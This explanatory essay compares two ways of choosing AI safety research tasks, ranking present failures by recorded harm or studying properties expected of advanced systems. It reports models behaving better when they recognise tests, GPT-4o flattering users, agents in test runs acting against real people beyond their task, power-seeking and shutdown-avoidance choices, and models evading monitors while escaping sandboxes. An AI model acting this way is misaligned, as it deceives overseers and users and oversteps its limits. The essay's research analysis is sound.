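# How to choose machine-learning safety research tasks: by the harm present failures do or by the properties expected of advanced systems

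## What are the two rules for choosing a safety research task?

Machine-learning safety research studies how AI systems cause harm, or might come to cause it, and how to prevent it. The field has far more known problems than people or money to work on them, from chatbots that invent facts to future systems that might resist correction. Researchers therefore have to choose, and they usually follow one of two common rules, whether or not they state it. The first is to rank the failures of systems now in use by the harm they do. The second is to start from the properties that researchers expect more capable systems to have and look for work relevant to those properties.

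Suppose a researcher has one free year and two possible projects. One is to make a legal assistant that law firms already use invent fewer court cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, traces the problem to 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving such material, most of them about people representing themselves, according to a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the count at 2,334 cases. Specialist legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinate (state invented material as fact) at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 study cited in UNC Law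 Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

The other project is to test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is taking a test. No one keeps a database of people harmed by this, so the case for the project rests on an argument about what could happen. Developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a very capable model that behaved well only under test would pass and then behave differently in use. Some gap already exists. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report measurements at OpenAI in which all six of their models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, which is less alarming than the reverse.

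Under the impact rule, a researcher chooses the task that addresses the present failures doing the most harm. This would be the citation project, because it addresses a problem with thousands of recorded cases, while the testing project addresses one with none. Under the property rule, a researcher chooses the task that bears on a property believed to be important for the safety of advanced systems, meaning AI systems markedly more capable than those in general use when the research is done. This would be the testing project, because people will have to test advanced systems too.

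The problem of hallucinated citations may be going away, which gives a follower of the property rule another reason not to work on it. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the unfinished fourth, and largely credits better models and tools for the fall. But Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that legal hallucination rates have not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next. Both could be right, because the number of court cases also falls when lawyers learn to check their citations, even if the models don't improve. The project may not be the best choice under the impact rule either. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, and a researcher with a wider choice might well find a failure that does more damage.

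Both rules use a few ordinary words in a fairly strict sense. A research agenda is a list of problems that a person or group plans to work on, in some order of priority. A task is an item from that list narrowed to the size of a project, with a result that other people can check. For example, "lower the rate at which this assistant cites cases that do not exist" is a task, but "make AI honest" is too broad to be one. A failure is behaviour that a system's makers or users did not want and that goes wrong on an actual occasion. Impact is the harm that failures of one kind do, counting how many people they affect and how badly.

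A property is a feature of a system that holds across many situations, including ones nobody has tried yet. Examples are behaving the same way whether or not anyone is watching and tending to invent sources. Inventing sources is also a present failure, so the two rules can sometimes lead to the same task. Most of the properties at issue concern what a model tends to do, not what it can do (its capabilities). A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that yields a score for comparing models, and a safety benchmark is one whose makers intend the score to show how safe a model is.

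On these definitions, it is easier to agree on a task's impact than on its relevance to a property. Impact can be measured in something like units, such as court filings, injuries or money lost, so two people with the same records can in principle compare two tasks and agree. Properties have no such unit, so two people following the property rule must first agree on an argument about systems that do not exist yet, and then on how closely a given task "bears on" the property, which is a vague phrase.

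*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes both ways of working as routes by which the field has historically arrived at its topics. In one, which the paper calls alignment theory, researchers start from a high-level risk and reason backward to a machine-learning problem concrete enough for experiments. The paper's example is the effort to align language models with human preferences. In the other, researchers find systematic flaws in current systems and patch them, as in work on distribution shift, where a model does well on familiar data but poorly on data unlike anything in its training.

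The routes resemble the two rules but don't match them exactly. The practice of patching flaws doesn't determine which flaw to patch first, so the impact rule is needed to set the order. Reasoning down from a risk can lead to a failure already visible in an existing product. This description of the routes also comes from critics. Ren and colleagues call the top-down route "intuition-driven" and don't trust either route to identify problems distinct from general ability, so they propose a third that starts from measured correlations between safety scores and capabilities.

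### The older quarrel over near-term and long-term risk

The two rules resemble, at least on the surface, the two sides of a dispute AI researchers have had for at least a decade. Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described the sides in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One group held that superintelligent computers, even if decades or centuries away, could cause a catastrophe so large that people should act now. The other group thought this speculative and premature, and preferred to work on existing problems such as race and gender bias, excessive violence by military robots and injuries from self-driving cars. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

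Two years later, Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the groups futurists and presentists and tried to explain their motives. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence as a grand intellectual goal. Others argue on ethical grounds that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and because there could be vastly more of them, even a small chance of an AI that changes the course of civilisation deserves attention. Presentists tend to like working on existing systems. They see long-term AI as untestable, and some fear that working on it would damage their reputations. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality behind objections to racial bias in sentencing software also leads some futurists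 to neglect that bias in favour of people not yet born.

Much of the later writing tried to reconcile the two sides. Baum pointed to work that serves both, such as research on stopping a machine from causing harmful side effects while it pursues its goal, which matters for both present military drones and a future superintelligence. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called the division into camps a mistake. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) called the gap "alleged" and argued for an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons.

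Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, republished by the Future of Life Institute, considered whether the two kinds of work compete for funding, talent and media attention. Krakovna argued that donors who cared about advanced AI would not otherwise have funded work on immediate problems, so funding for both could grow. The long-term field was also still too small to drain talent from other fields, and it attracted different people anyway. Only media attention seemed to be a real conflict, and Krakovna was happy for the press to stop writing about superintelligence altogether. This argument is persuasive about the budgets of 2018, but it doesn't help a researcher with one free year choose between the two kinds of work.

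Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things at once: whether the AI is current or much more advanced, whether its effects on society come soon or late, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and the same system can be near-term by one measure and long-term by another. For example, a biased algorithm in use today has current capabilities but could affect inequality for generations.

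Lumping the four together also leads people to rebut claims their opponents haven't made. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon, even though Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its coming soon.

The choice between the impact rule and the property rule is closest to their third item, certainty, because it depends on what a person will accept as evidence that a task matters. Someone who follows the impact rule requires a record of harm. Someone who follows the property rule will also accept an argument about what advanced systems are likely to be like, preferably supported by experiments, even if nobody has been hurt yet. A person can hold either standard regardless of which period they worry about.

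OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, combines a worry about advanced AI with a strong preference for present evidence. The company expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to start transforming the world within a few years. Yet it intended to release systems step by step and learn from what went wrong, rather than plan by "working backward from hypothetical end states".

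OpenAI's stated reason was that its view of AI progress had changed. It had once expected general intelligence to arrive in a leap, which researchers could only practise for in advance. It had come to expect a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which case the current system is the best available guide to the next. OpenAI only leans toward the impact rule, since in the same statement it promises early work on some risks that are not yet causing harm.

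Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the statement because he thought it tipped the company toward releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection is about the standard of proof, and it would apply equally whether the danger was one year away or fifty.

The opposite combination, a near-term worry with the property rule, sounds stranger but is consistent. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and who expects a much more capable model next year, has good reason to study that model's likely properties before its public release. When Baum first described the dispute, superintelligence could be centuries away, and "advanced" meant nearly the same thing as "long-term". For anyone who expects fast progress, advanced systems may now be a near-term concern.

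### Where the rules give different answers

Safety research tasks differ in how much harm the failures they address do now and in how relevant the work is to advanced systems. Rating tasks high or low on each gives four cells. The placements below are judgements, and some are easy to dispute.

| | Strong bearing on advanced systems | Weak bearing on advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Large present harm** | Defending models against inputs built to fool them; keeping AI agents within their assigned work | Invented citations in a legal assistant; racial bias in sentencing software |
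| **Small present harm** | Whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test | Wrong page numbers in citations of real cases |

Tasks in the top left cell qualify under both rules. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered so that a model gets them wrong. Krakovna in effect put them in this cell by calling them highly relevant in both the immediate and the longer term. Fixing a wrong page number belongs in the bottom right cell, where neither rule is met, because the error wastes only part of a clerk's afternoon and fixing it teaches little about anything else.

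The rules disagree only in the other two cells. A researcher following the impact rule studies sentencing bias before test recognition, because test recognition has done little harm so far. One following the property rule does the reverse. The closest example of harm from test recognition may be a case that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to know it was being evaluated.

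The grid also helps show why researchers disagree. Two researchers who argue over the citation project may follow different rules, or they may follow the same rule but put the project in different cells. Evidence can settle the second kind of disagreement. For example, if invented citations turned out to come from a habit of bluffing that persists as models improve, the project would move to the left-hand column, and a researcher who follows the property rule would want it too. Evidence helps much less when two researchers agree on the cell but still choose differently.

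Tasks also move between cells as models change. By late 2026 researchers could see in existing models some properties they had once only expected, so the rules now overlap more. The clearest case involves AI agents, programs that carry out long pieces of work on their own. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a test of hacking ability in which agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. It was one of several incidents across the sector in which agents under evaluation did things their operators had not intended. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened its controls.

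Test recognition may be moving the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of an Anthropic model a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7% in the newer version, but only from 57% to 53% in the older one. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

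## How are present failures ranked by their real-world impact?

To rank failures by impact, a researcher collects reports of them, groups them by cause, estimates how often each kind happens and how much harm it does, and then estimates how much of that harm a research project could remove. Risk managers already do most of this. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) notes, for instance, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends prioritising AI risks by their projected impact. Someone choosing a research project also needs to estimate how much harm the research could remove, because a very harmful failure is a poor choice if research can do little about it.

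Multiplying the estimates gives a score for each project:

priority = events per year × harm per event × share of harm the research could remove

The score is the amount of harm per year that the project is expected to prevent. Scores are comparable only between projects that need about the same resources, such as one year of a researcher's time. The score should also leave out harm that would disappear anyway. If the company behind a legal assistant is about to fix the assistant's citations, an outside project on the same problem would prevent very little harm.

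### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented. One unit of harm is the harm that one fake citation does.

| Failure | Events per year | Harm per event | Total harm | Share removable | Removable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations in court filings | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | one half | 5,000 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | 500 | 50 | 25,000 | one tenth | 2,500 |
| Chatbot conversations that worsen self-harm | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | two fifths | 8,000 |

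Ranking these failures by count puts citations first, and ranking them by total harm puts fraud first. The impact rule's full formula puts the self-harm conversations first, although they are the rarest of the three. Fraud drops to last place once the ranking includes the removable share.

The ranking is also sensitive to errors in its inputs. If one harmful conversation is as bad as 600 fake citations instead of 1,000, its row scores 4,800 and fake citations rank above it. The same happens if there are 12 such conversations a year instead of 20. Real estimates of both numbers can easily be wrong by more than that.

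### Grouping failures by cause

Researchers group failures by cause because a project usually addresses a cause. Two people might each lose their savings, one to a chatbot's bad financial advice and the other to a criminal who cloned a relative's voice. The harm is the same, but a project that prevented the first loss would probably not prevent the second.

Li and colleagues sorted 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI by hand, recording the harm, who suffered it and what went wrong. They used a list of 14 "failure modes" that includes hallucination, failed safety guardrails and malicious use. Most of the incidents came from how people used the systems, and most harmed someone other than the user. They therefore call for prioritizing non-technical remedies such as public education, disclosure and careful regulation.

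That finding matters for the last factor in the formula. A voice-cloning tool still works as its makers intended when a fraudster uses it, so making it more reliable won't prevent the fraud. If one company blocks the fraudster, the fraudster may be able to use another's tool. For these reasons, the example gives fraud a removable share of only a tenth. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the proportion of reported incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion blamed on a lack of capability or robustness fell.

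Most published breakdowns are less useful for choosing research because they sort incidents by subject or harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), for example, uses 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and health. These breakdowns rely mainly on news stories, which seldom explain what went wrong inside a system, so researchers often have to infer the causes. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept the criticism that such reports contain too little technical detail to help developers avoid repeating a mistake.

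### How incident databases count

Most of the data for ranking present failures comes from incident databases, public catalogues of reported events in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In April 2026 the first held 1,460 incidents and the second held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

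Contributors to the AI Incident Database send in news articles, court filings and social media posts, and editors decide what to do with them. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submit things they happen to read. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each record to have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. A record must also pass a "but-for" test, meaning that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors add later articles and lawsuits about the same event to the existing record.

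The rules are fairly exact about the failures in the worked example. A fake citation counts once it enters a court filing or some other document with consequences, but not if the lawyer catches it in a private draft. A voice-cloning scam counts as a near miss if a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers the money. A false or offensive chatbot reply doesn't count by itself. Editors also look for something further, such as a user who relied on the reply or suffered psychological injury.

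The OECD monitor is built automatically from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events, and language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant ones. An incident has led to harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of rights. A hazard could plausibly lead to one of these. The software collects articles about an event for four days and is likely to file anything published later as a separate event.

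The hazard category in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is very broad. Its entries dated 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligence could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. One incident entry from that day combines a British test, in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, with real attacks on Canadian government systems. The same Canadian breach also appears to have a separate entry. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the British test would normally not count as an incident.

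The OECD's total is larger, but not because the OECD has found six or ten times as much harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches in the United States for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were broader stories. Li and colleagues excluded the OECD monitor from their study because of its automatic curation and wider definition.

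Incident records can also represent very different amounts of harm. A record in the AI Incident Database may cover one victim or hundreds, and editors may enter a coordinated scam campaign as a single incident. The database held about 1,600 incidents of every kind by November 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Damien Charlotin's database, which covers only invented legal material, lists roughly 2,000 court decisions. Taking one count from each database can't show whether invented citations or fraud does more harm, because the two databases record cases differently.

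Even within one database, the counts partly reflect where people look for incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 records that editors added between February and April 2026. Scams using fake audio, images or video were the largest group, with 22 records. There were 10 records of credibility failures in legal and other formal documents, and 9 of chatbot cases involving self-harm and similar personal risks. Scams lead partly because Atherton was searching news sources in Southeastern Europe during those months, which brought in several 2023 and 2024 scams from Croatia and Bulgaria.

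Standard definitions would help, but Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus on what counted as an AI incident as of July 2025 (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). For now, a database is most useful for finding failures and learning what they look like. Its count can usually serve as a minimum for the first factor in the formula, since many events never reach the news.

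### Weighing unlike harms

The second factor, harm per event, requires someone to put lost money, injury and humiliation on one scale. Until recently, the databases gave little help even with judging the severity of a single event. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, a similar repository, and found that neither had a field for severity or cause. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had written a detailed scheme for classifying harm, but Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, report that people had applied it to only 214 incidents.

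Language models now rate the severity of some recorded AI incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses one to score the records of the AI Incident Database in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The project says the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The scores cover single incidents, so they miss harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. The OECD monitor also uses a model to rate severity, based on three news articles per event.

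These scales rank harms by severity, but the formula requires knowing how many times worse one harm is than another. Suppose everyone agrees that a conversation that worsens self-harm is worse than a fraud, and that a fraud is worse than a fake citation. They could still disagree about whether 20 such conversations outweigh 500 frauds or 10,000 fake citations. Numbering the levels from one to five and multiplying would give an answer, but only by assuming that a catastrophic harm is exactly five times as bad as a negligible one, which is implausible. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by ranking kinds of harm from ordered severity levels and stakeholders' views, without exact numerical weights. This better reflects what people know, but a ranking alone can't settle a trade-off between many small harms and a few grave ones, which researchers often face.

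Some harms are easier to quantify than others. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, or roughly $144,000 per complaint, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite. There is no comparable figure for a student whose classmates pass around a fake nude image. OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists financial loss and the number of people affected as quantifiable, and reputational and psychological harm as harder to quantify. A ranking that used only the easily quantified harms would favour work on fraud because its harm is easier to measure, whether or not it is worse.

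In practice, the people who code the incidents decide the weights. When an incident involved more than two harms, Li and colleagues kept the two they judged most severe, based on how many people were affected and how bad the harm could be. Where the reports didn't establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For example, one chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. Two of the researchers made these judgments and discussed their disagreements. This method is reasonable, but two other people could have reached different answers without making a mistake.

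There seems to be no agreed set of weights for AI harms, and more incident data wouldn't produce one, because putting a money value on dignity is a moral judgment. A researcher can at least publish the weights used and the values at which the ranking changes. In the worked example, self-harm conversations rank above fake citations as long as one conversation is worse than 625 fake citations. A reader who rejects the figure of 1,000 may well accept this lower threshold.

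### What company usage data could add

Incident databases collect harmful events but not the far larger number of occasions on which a system worked properly. AI companies are in a position to count both. With their data a researcher could replace a count of news stories with a calculation:

events per year = uses per year × failures per use

Self-driving cars are an example where good data make it possible to measure the real-world impact of failures. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the industry publishes estimates of miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that reported crashes involving injury or property damage fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The number of these crashes rose from 537 to 1,021, but estimated miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million.

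For chatbots and self-harm, the same researchers had to calculate the numbers from OpenAI's disclosures and estimates of chatbot traffic. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had also published how often different models gave undesirable answers in tests on such conversations. The paper estimates that Americans had about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose even though the rate per conversation fell from about 60% to 33%.

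The totals are quite uncertain. OpenAI tested conversations it had chosen for being difficult, so applying the failure rate to all conversations probably overstates the number of bad responses. The calculation also assumes other companies' chatbots have similar users and failure rates. Mengesha and colleagues give only 59% weight to their conclusion that use is growing while harm per use falls. The direction of change seems more believable than the totals, because an error that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out when years are compared.

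A researcher who switches from counting the 12 database records to counting the 4 million conversations also has to lower the harm assigned to each event. Many of the recorded events were suicides or serious self-harm, whereas an event in the second count is one bad response, which may have had no effect on the person. If the worked example used 4 million events and kept the weight at 1,000, every other AI failure would look trivial.

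The impact formula uses total harm, but the rate of harm per use also matters. A project that starts today will affect next year's harm, and forecasting that requires knowing whether harm is growing because systems are getting worse or because more people use them. The rate also helps estimate the share of harm that new research could remove. By the paper's estimates, the share of undesirable responses from ChatGPT's default model in these tests fell from about 60% in mid-2025 to 8% by the end of the year. This suggests that technical work can fix much of the problem and that OpenAI had already done a lot of that work, which would leave less harm for an outside researcher to remove, at least on ChatGPT. Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini as of May 2026.

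Outsiders depend on AI companies to choose what to measure, define a bad response and publish the results. So far, the law does little to change this. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but does not require authorities to publish them, and that California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events. For fraud, even full disclosure by AI companies would not provide the natural denominator, the number of attempted scams, because criminals don't report the attempts that fail.

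## Which serious problems does a ranking by recorded harm miss?

More disclosure by AI companies would improve the counts of known failures, but a ranking by recorded harm would still miss some serious problems. It can include a harm only after the harm has happened and someone has noticed it and connected it to an AI system. Some harms are so rare that they probably haven't been recorded yet.

### Harm that has not happened yet

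A failure that has not hurt anyone scores zero, even if researchers can already measure the behaviour behind it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was in roughly this position for two or three years.

In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, a behavior called sycophancy, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the finding to Google models ten times larger than any in the earlier study. These models tended to agree that 1 + 1 = 956,446 if the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed it. But according to a footnote in the paper, ChatGPT and Bard, which the public was using, showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests. Someone ranking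 present failures in August 2023 could therefore reasonably have left sycophancy out.

Two months later, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported sycophancy in five released models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. To look for a cause, the researchers analysed 15,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers, from a dataset that developers use for training. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also preferred truthful answers. Training a model on human approval could therefore make it more sycophantic.

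In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it about three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. For the update, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this signal had probably made the problem worse.

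No test that OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy. The results of its general behaviour tests looked good, as did those of a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users who liked it. OpenAI also had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

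This case only partly supports doing the research early. Sharma and colleagues had published their test questions 18 months before the update, so OpenAI's main problem was that it didn't use such tests, not a lack of research. Still, the company said within days that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Adding them would probably have taken longer if researchers had waited for recorded harm before working out how to measure sycophancy.

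It is also unclear how much harm sycophancy does. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions about things like investments and gifts. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it after leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had expected the chatbot to move people further apart. Even a chatbot told to be more sycophantic didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot.

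The decisions in the experiment were mostly economic, so it provides little evidence about a person in a mental health crisis, which was one of OpenAI's worries. But it shows how badly even informed people can forecast harm, which is a good reason to want records.

### Harm that nobody reports or blames on AI

Conlon and Schwardmann could measure the effect of sycophantic advice only because they had a comparison group. Outside an experiment, someone who makes a bad investment after a chatbot agrees with the idea can't know whether a more critical reply would have changed the decision. So even if everyone reported their losses honestly, a list of cases would not show how many of the losses were caused by chatbots.

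Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to record. Li and colleagues point out that both databases they used define an incident as a single event, which excludes most harm that accumulates over months or years. Their examples include the loss of critical thinking and the devaluation of human creativity. A student who gets a chatbot to write every essay may never learn to write well, but this doesn't happen on a particular day, so there is no incident to report.

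People also hide some uses of AI. Students and employees who use it against the rules have a reason to keep quiet, so Li and colleagues think such use may be common even though it is rarely reported. They suspect that failures in building and testing AI products are also underreported, because companies have little incentive or obligation to publish them. Deepfake impersonations may be overreported because they are sensational and fairly easy to understand. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents in Li and colleagues' data, and failed safety guardrails contributed to only 13. Some of that difference is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the data.

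Mengesha and colleagues add that databases built from news stories over-represent dramatic events reported in English. They searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots and self-harm and found only two cases from 2024, both suicides, although they estimate there were 2.4 million bad responses that year. We can't tell from two cases whether ten of those responses did serious harm or ten thousand. They recommend surveys and data from the platforms for harms that are too private or too widespread for individual reports, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent.

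Under-reporting distorts the ranking because some kinds of failure are reported more often than others. If databases contained one in every hundred failures of each kind, the totals would be too low but their order would be correct. But a fatal crash involving a self-driving car is much more likely to make the news than an employee secretly pasting medical records into a chatbot. The ranking therefore favours research on visible failures, which companies already have a commercial reason to fix.

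### Rare disasters

Suppose that, out of every 10,000 failures of some kind, 9,999 do one unit of harm each and the last does 1,000,000. The average harm per failure is then

(9,999 × 1 + 1 × 1,000,000) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 101

A researcher cannot get the right answer by averaging the harm in a record of 1,000 such failures. The chance that the record contains no disaster is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, and the average is then 1, which is far too low. If the record contains one disaster, the average is about 1,001, which is ten times too high.

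Collecting more data helps only slowly, because the researcher would need about 30,000 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster. A record of 1,000 failures without a disaster is still compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a disaster rate of up to 3 in 1,000, which would put the true average harm at about 3,000.

This calculation treats the record as a random sample, but databases over-represent dramatic events, so any past disaster would probably be in one of them. The main difficulty with rare disasters is that the history of AI failures is still short, which better reporting can't change.

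Recording near misses can help. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every disaster. Then a record of 1,000 events would contain about ten near misses, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 1 in 20,000. The researcher would know about the danger, but couldn't use a record without disasters to work out how often a near miss turns into one.

The hazards in the OECD monitor and the near misses in the AI Incident Database partly serve this purpose. Publishing such events can also lead to repairs. In 2026, agents in one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests acted against real people. The institute then published a report and promised to limit internet access more tightly, monitor tests live and review how it designs them. But most organisations don't have to report anything. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU, California and New York required or encouraged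 AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers can sometimes estimate how often a rare failure will happen before they have seen it. A model can answer the same query differently each time, but an ordinary test sends each query once and records whether the answer was bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that a query will produce the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will nearly always pass an ordinary test, but if people send it a million times, it will produce the bad behaviour about 1,000 times.

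They then use the ten test queries with the highest probabilities to predict how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query among n queries, it roughly follows a power law:

−log p ≈ c × n^(−k)

The test data determine the constants c and k. As a made-up example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in 9 million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 3,000. Then −log p (using natural logarithms) has halved from 16 to 8. If it keeps halving each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the worst query will have a probability of about 1 in 55 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 7 among 100,000. A developer who had asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

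To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small part of each set and compared them with results from a much larger part. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In a wider set of tests that included samples of only 100 queries, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

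The method also worked fairly well for harmful choices that a model might make without a malicious user, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the standing instructions that tell the model its job, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose the harmful answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. As they acknowledge, a model may behave differently in real work than it does when answering multiple-choice questions.

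A tenfold error is large, but the usual error in the disaster example was 101-fold. More seriously, the method assumes people will keep sending the same kinds of queries, when criminals change their approach after one fails and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while popular models receive billions a day. Someone has to think of a behaviour before testing for it, and the forecast covers only how often it will happen, so the harm per event has to be estimated separately.

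### Safeguards that weaken before anyone needs them

Safeguards on AI systems can fail without doing any harm until they are needed, just as a smoke alarm with a flat battery does no harm until there is a fire. For example, developers often use one AI model to monitor another that is working as an agent. The monitor reads what the agent does and the reasoning it writes down as it works, so that developers can stop the agent before it causes harm.

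Suppose agents attempt something harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks, and the monitor catches 95% of these attempts. One task in 2 million then does harm. If the monitor gets worse and catches only 80%, one task in 500,000 does harm, which is four times as many. But after 100,000 tasks there is still an 82% chance that no task has done harm, compared with 95% for the better monitor, so the record will probably look the same in both cases.

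Something like this may be happening now. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests of new models before release. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI says no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

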